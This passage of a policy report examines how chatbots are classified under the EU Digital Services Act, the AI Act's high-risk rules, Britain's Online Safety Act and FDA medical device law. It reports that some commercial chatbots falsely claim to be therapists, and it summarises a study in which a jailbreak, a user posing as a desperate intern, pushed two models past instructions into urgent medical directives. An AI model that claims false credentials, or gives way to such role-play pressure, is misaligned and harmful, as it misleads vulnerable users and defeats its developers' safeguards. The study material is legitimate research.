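Reports differ on when these duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave the end of November 2026, and PPC Land gave the end of December. The European Commission's official notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027." Four months from August 31 runs to the end of December, so PPC Land's date is consistent with the notice, while MLex's would have allowed only three months. The extra duties therefore hadn't taken effect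 by early December.

### Does the label cover ordinary conversation?

The father's question about election candidates now falls fairly clearly under the DSA's strictest rules if ChatGPT searches the web to answer it, but his daughter's conversation may not. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* cites Politico's reporting that the designation does not cover most of the chatbot's conversations. If that is right, even a discussion about whom to vote for might not be covered.

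Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine, who proposed treating ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023, are less sure. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), they write that the decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages, a precedent that favours the narrow reading. But the DSA also requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems," and they think the chat function could be one.

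This is probably the best argument for covering the daughter's conversations, because it doesn't depend on treating comfort for a teenager as a search. It also fits how ChatGPT works, since the system determines when to search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. If the daughter asks about panic attacks, she may get one answer based on websites and the next from the model alone, in the same conversation and the same reassuring tone. An assessment that covered only the answers based on websites would miss much of what could go wrong.

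Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even with web access switched off, because its training stored information from much of the internet in a form that works somewhat like an index. This is harder to accept because the definition requires searches of websites, and a model without web access doesn't visit any. By their reasoning, almost any large language model offered to the public could be a search engine.

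One argument for leaving conversations out is that the DSA mainly targets content that spreads, and a private exchange with a chatbot doesn't reach the public as a social network post does. Closer supervision of intimate conversations could also create privacy risks. But a flaw in a popular model can recur in millions of private conversations, even if no one shares them. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told reporters that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine." She worries that emotional dependency and manipulative design fall outside the law's strongest duties.

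The AI Act may not help the daughter much either. It requires developers of the most powerful models to manage systemic risks, but The Next Web points out that the expert guidance concentrates on dangers such as weapons, hacking and loss of control. Her situation looks like the result of an unforeseen gap rather than an attempt to game the rules, since the DSA's drafters finished before ChatGPT existed and OpenAI declared the user numbers that led to its designation. The size of the gap depends on the text of the Commission's decision, which The Next Web had not seen when it published its report.

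### Why the Commission might have avoided "platform"

The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox on the same day, but as very large online platforms. A platform stores its users' content and spreads it to the public. EU law protects companies that host other people's content from liability for illegal material if they don't know about it, or if they act quickly to remove it once they do.

Calling ChatGPT a platform would have raised the question of whether that protection covers its answers. The Next Web argues that the label would have implied that the answers are other people's material, a valuable concession to OpenAI because ChatGPT generates them itself. Philipp Hacker and colleagues had already objected to treating language models as hosts in 2023, because the model, rather than the user, produces the text.

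The label would not necessarily have had that effect, however. Some parts of ChatGPT do resemble a platform. Paying users can build "custom GPTs," versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files, and publish them for any registered user to find. OpenAI stores those instructions for the people who wrote them, so it could be a host for the instructions but not for the model's output. A court could make that distinction, although OpenAI's lawyers could have argued for broader legal protection.

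Classifying an AI system as a search engine doesn't remove the problem entirely. The DSA doesn't specify which kind of intermediary a search engine is, and Lorente and Gardhouse believe it is also a type of host. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part something closer to a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no class for the publishing part because it was written for companies that handle other people's content.

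### Britain's one-to-one chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 classifies services differently but leaves a similar gap. It covers services on which one user can come across another user's content, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. A service doesn't need millions of users to fall under the Act, although the largest have extra duties.

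In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom, the regulator, explained how these classes apply to chatbots. If users can build a chatbot and share it with others, the service is a user-to-user service. If the chatbot searches several websites, it is a search service. But a chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only to the person using it, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. An app that offers the daughter a single artificial friend could therefore fall outside it, while a rival where she might have exactly the same conversation would be covered if it also let users publish characters they had made.

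The gap became a political problem in January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people at users' request. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where users were sharing the pictures. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. It therefore had less power over the same company's image generator as a standalone service than when it worked through a social network.

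In February 2026 Keir Starmer's government promised to make every chatbot provider follow the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. It then amended its Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers change the Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. This power doesn't place any duty on a chatbot until ministers use it. Such a power lets a government respond to new products without passing another Act of Parliament, but it also lets ministers rewrite a statute with much less debate.

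The amendment also concerns only illegal content, and a chatbot that encourages a lonely fifteen-year-old to stop seeing her friends may never produce any. The government consulted separately on restricting children's use of chatbots. Those restrictions would apply based on the user's age, whatever the chatbot searches or shares.

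## When does the EU AI Act treat a general-purpose system as high-risk?

The man who pasted forty CVs into a general assistant was using it for recruitment, one of the uses that can make an AI system high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Whether the assistant itself is high-risk depends mostly on how its maker presents it. On the European Commission's current reading, a maker that sells an assistant for almost any purpose must clearly rule out uses such as hiring to keep it from being classed as high-risk.

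The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses the system has to tell applicants, and a rejected applicant can ask what part it played in the decision. If a system isn't high-risk, these duties don't apply, although discrimination and data protection law still do. (The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest of those depend mainly on how much computing power went into training.)

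### Five questions about a CV-ranking tool

The test is in Article 6 of the Act and comes down to five questions.

| Question | Tool sold for ranking CVs | General assistant used to rank CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, unless it only applies fixed rules | Yes |
| Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment? | No | Usually not |
| Does its maker intend it for a use on the Act's list? | Yes, recruitment | Depends on how the maker presents it |
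| Does an exception for minor tasks apply? | No, because a ranking influences who gets the job | No, if hiring is an intended use |
| Does it profile people? | Yes, which would cancel an exception anyway | Yes, when it assesses applicants |

The Act gives few examples. The Commission had until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, but it released only a draft, on May 19. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are therefore the best available guide to how regulators will read Article 6. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of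 Justice could reject them.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A spreadsheet that awards job applicants two points for a degree and one for each year of experience probably doesn't do that. An employer who ranks applicants with it would then fall outside the Act, even if the formula is as unfair to parents who took career breaks as an AI system might be.

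Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including education, policing and employment, and names particular uses within each. In employment, the list covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. A tool that produces a "top 5" of candidates is covered even if a recruiter can overrule it because, in the European Commission's view, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Coverage also depends on whom the tool serves. An employment agency's program that matches jobseekers with vacancies is covered, but a program that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not if only the jobseeker sees the results.

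A system on the list can still escape under Article 6(3), which has four exceptions. A system qualifies if its maker intends it only to:

- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier decision-making patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that comes later

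In the European Commission's published examples for recruitment, a program is exempt if it only files CVs in a searchable database, schedules interviews, or checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register. A program that writes job descriptions is also exempt if a recruiter chooses the qualifications, but it is high-risk if it chooses them itself. A system that meets one of the four conditions is exempt even if some risk remains, and its maker doesn't have to show separately that it is safe.

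A system cannot qualify for an exception if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, reliability or health. A CV ranker profiles every applicant, so it is high-risk. A program that looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring decisions is exempt, but it becomes high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters who made those decisions.

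A firm might try to avoid the high-risk classification by dividing its CV ranker into modules. One module could extract skills from each CV, another could compare them with the job description and a third could sort the results, and the firm could claim an exception for each. Under the draft's anti-evasion rule, the Commission would treat the modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same rule would apply to AI agents that work together.

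### When the maker excludes nothing

Whether a general assistant is on the Act's high-risk list depends on the uses its maker specifies in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. If none of these mention hiring, then hiring is arguably not an intended use.

Paragraph 12 of the draft reverses that conclusion when a maker presents a system as broadly useful and does not "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses." The Commission would then treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, so the system would be high-risk.

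Suppose three companies sell equally capable assistants. The first advertises its assistant for any task at work and excludes nothing, so the assistant is high-risk. The second bans use in hiring in its terms of service, but its website shows a manager using the assistant to shortlist applicants. That assistant is also high-risk, because under paragraph 12 a disclaimer alone doesn't exempt an assistant whose maker promotes the excluded use elsewhere. The third excludes hiring and every other listed use in its terms, advertising and manuals. Its assistant is probably not high-risk, even if it would still rank CVs when asked.

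The exceptions in Article 6(3) won't help the first two companies much, because an assistant sold for any task isn't limited to filing CVs. A policy that bans hiring decisions "without human review" probably wouldn't help either, since the Commission doesn't think human review changes a system's purpose.

Paragraph 12 is nearly the opposite of American supplement law, which lets a maker stay in the lighter class by keeping quiet about disease.

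The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the paragraph provides clarity, but a court might not accept it. The Act defines intended purpose as the use "specified" in the provider's materials, and failing to exclude a use is hardly the same as specifying it. The Commission also infers intention partly from what is foreseeable, although the Act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as outside the intended purpose. In the paragraph's favour, the Act's preamble says that a general-purpose system may be high-risk by itself, which would rarely happen if providers could avoid it by being vague about intended uses.

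It is also unclear how a maker that excludes no uses could comply. Its assistant would presumably be intended for marking exams, scoring credit and examining asylum claims as well as for hiring, and the maker would have to show that it performs acceptably at all of these tasks. Most makers will probably exclude the listed uses instead. They lose little by doing so unless they want to sell to human resources departments, in which case they face the same problem Fisher-Price faced when it considered calling the Sleeper a Soother.

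A clear exclusion can protect the company, but it may not change much for job applicants, because nothing in paragraph 12 requires an assistant to refuse when someone asks it to rank CVs.

### When the employer becomes the provider

If the maker has excluded hiring from the assistant's intended uses, the man's firm may have to take over the duties of a provider. Under Article 25, a business becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk.

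It is hard to say whether pasting in forty CVs counts as changing the assistant's purpose. The man did not alter the product, and a lawyer could call what he did misuse. An employer who writes standing instructions for the assistant to score every applicant, and then gives it to all its managers, looks much more like the creator of a hiring tool. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

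If the man is the provider, he has to manage risks and write technical documentation for a system whose workings he can't see. Small firms may use a simplified form for the documentation, but few seem likely to complete even that before hiring a receptionist.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and addressed part of this problem. The original maker of a system already had to cooperate with a business that becomes its new provider. The amendment specifies that this includes supplying adequate documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing, and it lets authorities fine a maker that doesn't cooperate.

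But the maker does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. So the exclusion that keeps an assistant out of the high-risk class can also free its maker from helping an employer who ignores that exclusion. By contrast, when a start-up builds a hiring product on a large developer's model, the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the start-up needs.

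### Is the exception a loophole?

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act classified every system intended for a listed use as high-risk, with no exception for minor tasks. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, applied the draft rules to 106 systems from company functions such as marketing, production and human resources. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share of its sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

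The sample wasn't random and the rules have changed since, so these figures can't show how many systems are high-risk today. But they help explain why businesses wanted clearer limits.

Later in 2023, as lawmakers negotiated over exceptions, more than a hundred civil society groups called the idea a dangerous loophole. They argued that developers would decide whether the rules applied to them, and would have a good reason to decide that they didn't. The European Parliament's lawyers also criticised an early version of the exceptions, but the final Act still relies on self-classification.

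Companies have an incentive to use the exceptions, but calling them a "loophole" overstates how broad they are. The profiling rule excludes most systems that judge individuals from the exceptions, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret the four conditions narrowly. The systems that still qualify mostly do jobs like filing and scheduling, where a full risk assessment would add little protection. For example, job applicants would gain very little from a full assessment of a program that sends interview reminders.

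The Commission also defends the list's narrow scope, arguing that most AI systems in the eight areas fall outside the listed uses and that regulating them all would impose unnecessary burdens. This is plausible, given how much office software now contains some AI, but the draft includes no count of systems or measure of their risk to support it.

A stronger criticism is that outsiders can't easily check a maker's decision. A maker that relies on an exception has to write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement. The European Parliament and Council kept it because they still considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they shortened the form. The entry must still name the exception but no longer has to summarise the maker's reasons or list the countries where the system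 is on sale. A regulator can demand the full assessment, but the Act doesn't give a rejected applicant that right. The FDA's proposed short form for self-declared food ingredients has much the same weakness.

A regulator that disagrees with a maker's classification can order the maker to comply. If the maker misclassified the system to circumvent the rules, the regulator can also fine it. Fines for breaking a provider's duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In the earlier model, F is large but p may be small, because proving that a company meant to evade the rules usually takes internal documents.

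### Lifts, machines and medical devices

A general-purpose system can also become high-risk as part of a physical product. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system inside one of these products is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment because of risks to health or safety.

The 2026 amendment changed how the Act defines a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation, with no bearing on safety, doesn't count. But a system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever purpose its maker intended.

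Suppose a manufacturer gives a lift a voice assistant as a convenience, so that passengers can say which floor they want. The assistant is a safety component if a malfunction could make the lift move with its doors open, but not if a malfunction would only take someone to the wrong floor.

The original Act also had a failure test, but the amendment makes clear that this test overrides the exclusion for convenience features. The failure test is harder for a manufacturer to get around than a test of purpose because an engineer can examine what happens when the component fails. But Article 6 still refers to a system "intended to be used" as a safety component, so a manufacturer might argue that its intentions matter.

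The amendment also moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk systems in Section A products, but they apply to those in Section B products only through the law on that type of product. The Commission must therefore add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028, when the Act's own rules for products begin. If it does so on time, manufacturers will follow one law instead of two, and people who work beside robots should have similar protection. If it is late, the robots' AI could be exempt from those requirements until they are added.

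In December 2025 the Commission proposed a similar move for medical devices and diagnostic tests, as part of a separate reform of device law. Manufacturers have a reasonable case for it, since many already need an outside body to assess their products. But patients' protection would then depend on how fully device law reproduced the AI Act's requirements on matters such as biased data.

That proposal had not become law when the Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the amendment left both kinds of product in Section A. Their makers may still get some relief, because the Commission must identify by August 2, 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit for Section A products where another law already gives equal protection.

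### Rules that start in December 2027

None of these rules apply yet. The amendment postponed the rules for listed uses, including recruitment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They published one standard, on quality management, that month and were still developing the rest.

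The delay also gives makers a reason to launch early. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start, including later copies of the same model, doesn't have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design. (If the system is intended for public authorities, its maker has until August 2, 2030 to comply.) A company that launches a CV ranker in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that launches an identical product in January 2028 would have to meet them from the start.

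General assistants will probably lose this protection sooner because their makers update them often, although companies and regulators may disagree about which updates are significant.

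## When does a health chatbot count as a medical device?

When the father asked a general assistant about a rash and a fever, it gave the sort of answer a doctor might give. Under American law, that alone doesn't make the assistant a medical device, because its status, like the calcium tablet's, depends on its intended use.

The FDA can look past a maker's label, as it did with the peptide sellers. It is less clear whether a company intends a medical use simply because it knows that customers ask about their symptoms. Under a 2021 amendment to the FDA's regulations, such knowledge alone doesn't give a device a new intended use. But the amendment covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted, and only their use by health professionals, so the maker of a chatbot for the public can't rely on it directly.

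### Software that advises doctors

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support software out of the device class. The term covers programs that help people make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads the four conditions. To escape the device rules, the software must:

- not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors
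- work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines
- support or give recommendations to a health professional
- let that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software

The exemption makes sense if the doctor actually checks the software's suggestion. People tend to accept what a computer suggests, a habit known as automation bias, and the FDA notes that it gets worse when they have little time. The agency therefore doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack from smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid the device rules in practice, but not if it estimates the risk over the next 24 hours.

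The FDA rewrote this guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that the FDA removed this language. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules for this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

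This is an improvement in one respect, because the old policy gave makers a reason to pad a correct answer with worse ones. But unlike an exemption in the statute, the FDA's non-enforcement policy can be withdrawn without an Act of Congress. The National Law Review reported that the agency made this change without asking for public comment. The law firm Covington didn't see a fundamental deregulatory shift, since the agency kept many of its earlier policies (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)).

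Software for patients is treated differently because the third condition mentions only health professionals. The FDA considers software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device. A doctor can check a suggested diagnosis against the examination and the guidelines, but most patients can't. However, the agency declines to enforce the rules against many low-risk health apps, and the wellness exemption that Whoop relied on covers others.

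### One model, three products

Suppose three companies build products on the same language model. One sells a general chatbot with a notice that its answers are not medical advice. Another sells the model to the public as a symptom checker. The third sells hospitals a tool that drafts diagnoses for doctors.

| Question | General chatbot | Symptom checker | Hospital tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the maker intend a medical use? | It denies this, though its marketing might suggest otherwise | Yes | Yes |
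| Does the software avoid images and signals? | Not if users can upload a photo of a rash | Depends on the design | Yes, if it reads only notes and results |
| Does it advise a health professional? | Not mainly | No | Yes |
| Can that professional check the basis? | Not relevant | Not relevant | Only if the tool shows enough of it |
| Likely status | Outside the device rules in current practice | Device | Exempt if it meets all four conditions |

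The general chatbot falls outside the definition of a medical device because of its intended use, not because of the Cures Act exemption, whose conditions it would fail. The notice helps its maker only as evidence of that intended use. If the company's advertisements show a parent asking about a child's rash, the FDA could discount the notice, as it did Whoop's disclaimer.

ChatGPT Health is closer to counting as a medical device. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 as a separate part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records, and said it wasn't for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use already includes "symptom-based diagnosis and referral" and that the FDA should step in. They have a point, because a product built around medical records has a much more specific purpose than a general assistant. But explaining a test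 result or helping someone prepare for an appointment isn't necessarily diagnosis.

The symptom checker is a device even though it uses the same model as the general chatbot, but its maker might still avoid FDA review. Under an older policy for mobile apps, the FDA doesn't enforce the rules against software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. It is doubtful that the policy covers a chatbot that can discuss any symptom and suggest a treatment, because a conversation doesn't have a limited number of outputs as a checklist does.

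The hospital tool has the clearest route to exemption. The FDA's examples of exempt software include software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, for a doctor to review and finalise. It can suggest a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. But if the tool also analyses the patient's scan, it is a device. Even an ordinary phone photo counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A tool that analyses a photo of a rash would therefore not be exempt, though one that works from a dermatologist's written description might be.

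The fourth condition may be the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software and what data they used. For example, it considers a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram to be a device because doctors can't tell which details influenced its advice. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any diagnosis, but that justification may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A link to the guideline it used would give the doctor something to check.

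Some vendors will probably leave out images or stick to administrative tasks to stay exempt. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." This can be legitimate, since a tool that only drafts letters poses less risk than one that reads scans, but it's a problem if a vendor removes information that would have made the diagnosis more accurate.

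### What happens when a general model gets a medical emergency

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep a general model within the exemption for decision support. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 the FDA's conditions for non-device software, in some runs with worked examples, and told the models to follow them. They then asked about preventive care and about emergencies in several areas of medicine.

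The answers on preventive care generally met the conditions. In the emergencies, both models readily offered specific diagnoses and told the user what to do, and the exemption doesn't cover such urgent directions. The researchers also tried a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's restrictions, in which the user posed as a desperate medical intern. Between 36% and 80% of the answers to it were device-like, depending on the model and the instructions.

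The study used a small set of invented scenarios, and its models are now several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to what today's assistants do. A regulator would learn more from repeating the study on current models. Advice can also be "device-like" without being dangerous. The advice in the study was largely in line with medical standards, and telling someone to call an ambulance is usually better than declining to comment.

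The results don't make either model a medical device in law, because classification depends on intended use, not output. They do show that a maker can't reliably keep a general model out of medicine by telling it what the law says. Weissman and colleagues concluded only that regulation is needed if such models are formally deployed for clinical use.

Disclaimers have also become rarer. EMARKETER described a study of models from 2022 to 2025 in which the share of medical answers with a disclaimer fell from 26% to 1%. The study didn't count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, so users may have had more warning than the figures suggest. Still, a company that relies on a notice in its terms of service has a weaker case that its chatbot isn't a medical device if the notice almost never appears beside the advice.

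### The FDA's grid

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. On August 18 the agency published a discussion paper on how it might assess them. The paper contains 26 questions and isn't even draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

The FDA's main idea is a grid with two axes. The first is how much the software does, divided into four levels. For example, an app might explain what a blood-pressure drug does (non-directive), tell the patient to double the dose (action-directing), order the new dose under a doctor's supervision, or order it without supervision (autonomous). The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Risk rises along both axes, so an autonomous tool that sends stretching reminders could rank below a non-directive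 one that explains chest pain.

The FDA models its approach to testing on how doctors qualify. A device's maker would first test it on a set of standard cases, much like an exam, a step the agency calls benchmarking. The maker would then test it in conditions closer to practice, for instance by running it silently alongside doctors and comparing the results. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in the past, and that some of the monitoring might need new legal powers.

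None of this settles whether a general assistant is a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid ranks functions that are already devices and doesn't help developers determine whether their product is one. The FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of the generative AI functions now spreading in healthcare may lie outside its focus, but doesn't specify which. The agency would assess the finished device, not the underlying model. Developers of general models could send the FDA confidential information about them, which device makers could then cite in their own applications, but this would be voluntary.

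The paper drew more than 500 comments (RAPS's *GenAI*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before applying the grid, and to avoid presuming that software is riskier because a patient uses it. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it warned that sharp lines between the boxes would lead companies to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk." This is Goodhart's boundary problem, and the Chamber's remedy of scaling the duties gradually is sensible. But scaling duties within the device class would not change the sharpest line, between a device with duties and a chatbot with none.

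Groups representing doctors and hospitals worried more about blame. They argued that makers should be responsible for a device's safety and performance because makers are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Their argument is in tension with the Cures Act exemption, which leaves a tool unregulated because a doctor is supposed to check it.

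Some patient advocates want the FDA to oversee more than products labeled as medical. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA probably couldn't do this under the current definition of a medical device unless it inferred a medical purpose from how people use a product.

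### "You may have" and "you have"

British and EU device law also start from the maker's intended purpose. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered a system for recording electrical signals from the brain that its maker said wasn't for medical use. The court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. The maker of a general chatbot can rely on the same principle, although regulators judge intended purpose from promotional material as well as the instructions.

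The hospital tool would face stricter rules in Europe, because EU law has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. In 2017 the same court held that prescribing software was a device if it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of software that can be exempt. The EU's current regulation also normally puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it.

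On February 5, 2026, Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop on how to define the purpose of products built on language models. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the views of attendees from industry, the health service, universities and patient groups, and is not agency policy.

The delegates discussed two real products. Numan, a digital health company, offers its chatbot, Nu, as a wellness coach and planned to have it explain customers' blood tests. The delegates thought Nu might become a medical device once it interpreted an individual's results. TORTUS makes software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. It had declared its product a class I device, the lowest-risk class, and wanted to know when a summary becomes advice. Even a summary can cause harm, since one that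 leaves out an allergy could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.

Much of the discussion was about wording. The delegates thought that "You have this disease" suggested a device, but that "You may have this disease" did not. If regulators adopted that test, a maker could avoid the device rules by adding the word "may," much as a supplement seller writes "maintains" instead of "lowers." The test also fits poorly with British guidance on the risk class of products that are already devices. Under that guidance, even an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct one if the product is used by the public.

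Context also made classification difficult. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally a lifestyle tip, but the delegates thought it could be medical advice for someone taking an obesity drug. They concluded that a disclaimer wasn't enough and that a product's actual function and risks should decide its status. This is a better test than the product's wording, but a general chatbot would often count as a medical device under it, and current law starts with what the manufacturer intended.

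The delegates also saw that if a regulated health chatbot refuses questions outside its tested purpose, its users may switch to a general one that answers everything. They therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice.

### Woebot closes

Woebot seems to support that fear. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched it in 2017 as a chatbot that used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment for depression and anxiety. People at the company wrote its replies in advance, so it couldn't generate a harmful one. About 1.5 million people had used the app before the company shut it down on June 30, 2025. Darcy told STAT, a health news site, that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation, and that the agency hadn't worked out how to handle the newer language models.

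Meanwhile, people were having similar conversations with general chatbots whose makers had not applied for any authorization. At an FDA advisory meeting in late 2025, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. He also said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists (MedTech Dive). The lonely fifteen-year-old using her father's assistant would be having one of these conversations with a product that no device regulator had tested.

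Woebot had operated for eight years without FDA authorisation, so the law didn't stop it from offering a supportive chatbot. Becoming an authorised treatment was expensive. Companies that don't state a medical purpose still face legal risk, because the FDA can infer one and they remain subject to consumer protection law and lawsuits over injuries. In August 2025 Illinois also banned companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional.

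Woebot may also have closed for commercial reasons. Pear Therapeutics won FDA authorisation for an addiction app in 2017 but went bankrupt in 2023, after too few insurers agreed to pay for its products. Darcy's account of Woebot may be right, but she founded the company and so isn't a neutral source, and authorisation might not have kept it open.

The duty to prove safety and effectiveness before launch falls mainly on makers who say their product treats or diagnoses something. A company with good evidence that its chatbot relieves depression must go through FDA review before advertising this, while a company that never studied the question can sell a general assistant at once. In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) propose classifying products by function, so that a language model that behaves like a therapist would fall under medical regulation.

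The FDA has started to reduce the regulatory burden through a pilot called TEMPO, which lets some companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice. The pilot may help future companies like Woebot, but it also means that patients will use a product before the FDA has judged whether it works.

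### The case for letting people ask

Stopping general chatbots from discussing medicine, as the British delegates proposed, would deprive many people of useful information. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Many of them presumably can't get an appointment soon, can't afford one, or want to understand what a doctor told them in a rushed visit. Nobody needs the FDA's permission to publish a medical encyclopedia, and a chatbot that explains the same material more plainly could be more useful.

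Refusing to answer can also do harm. If the father describes a fever and a rash that doesn't fade when pressed, he needs to hear at once that it could be meningitis. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to count both kinds of mistake, sending people to hospital needlessly and failing to send those who should go. That seems right, and the same test applies to a rule that would make assistants say nothing.

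How much people gain from asking is less certain than how many ask. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others received good suggestions but didn't act on them. Models newer than those tested may be better at asking for missing details. But a developer wouldn't find this problem by giving its model a medical exam, because it appeared only when ordinary people used the chatbot.

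## Do size thresholds leave powerful AI models outside frontier rules?

A health chatbot's legal status depends mostly on what its maker says it is for. Rules for the most powerful AI models instead set a numerical threshold, usually for the amount of computation used in training. Developers can't change that amount by rewording their marketing, but firms also adjust their behaviour to numerical limits. Economists measure this by looking for bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a limit.

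### Heavier cars and smaller banks

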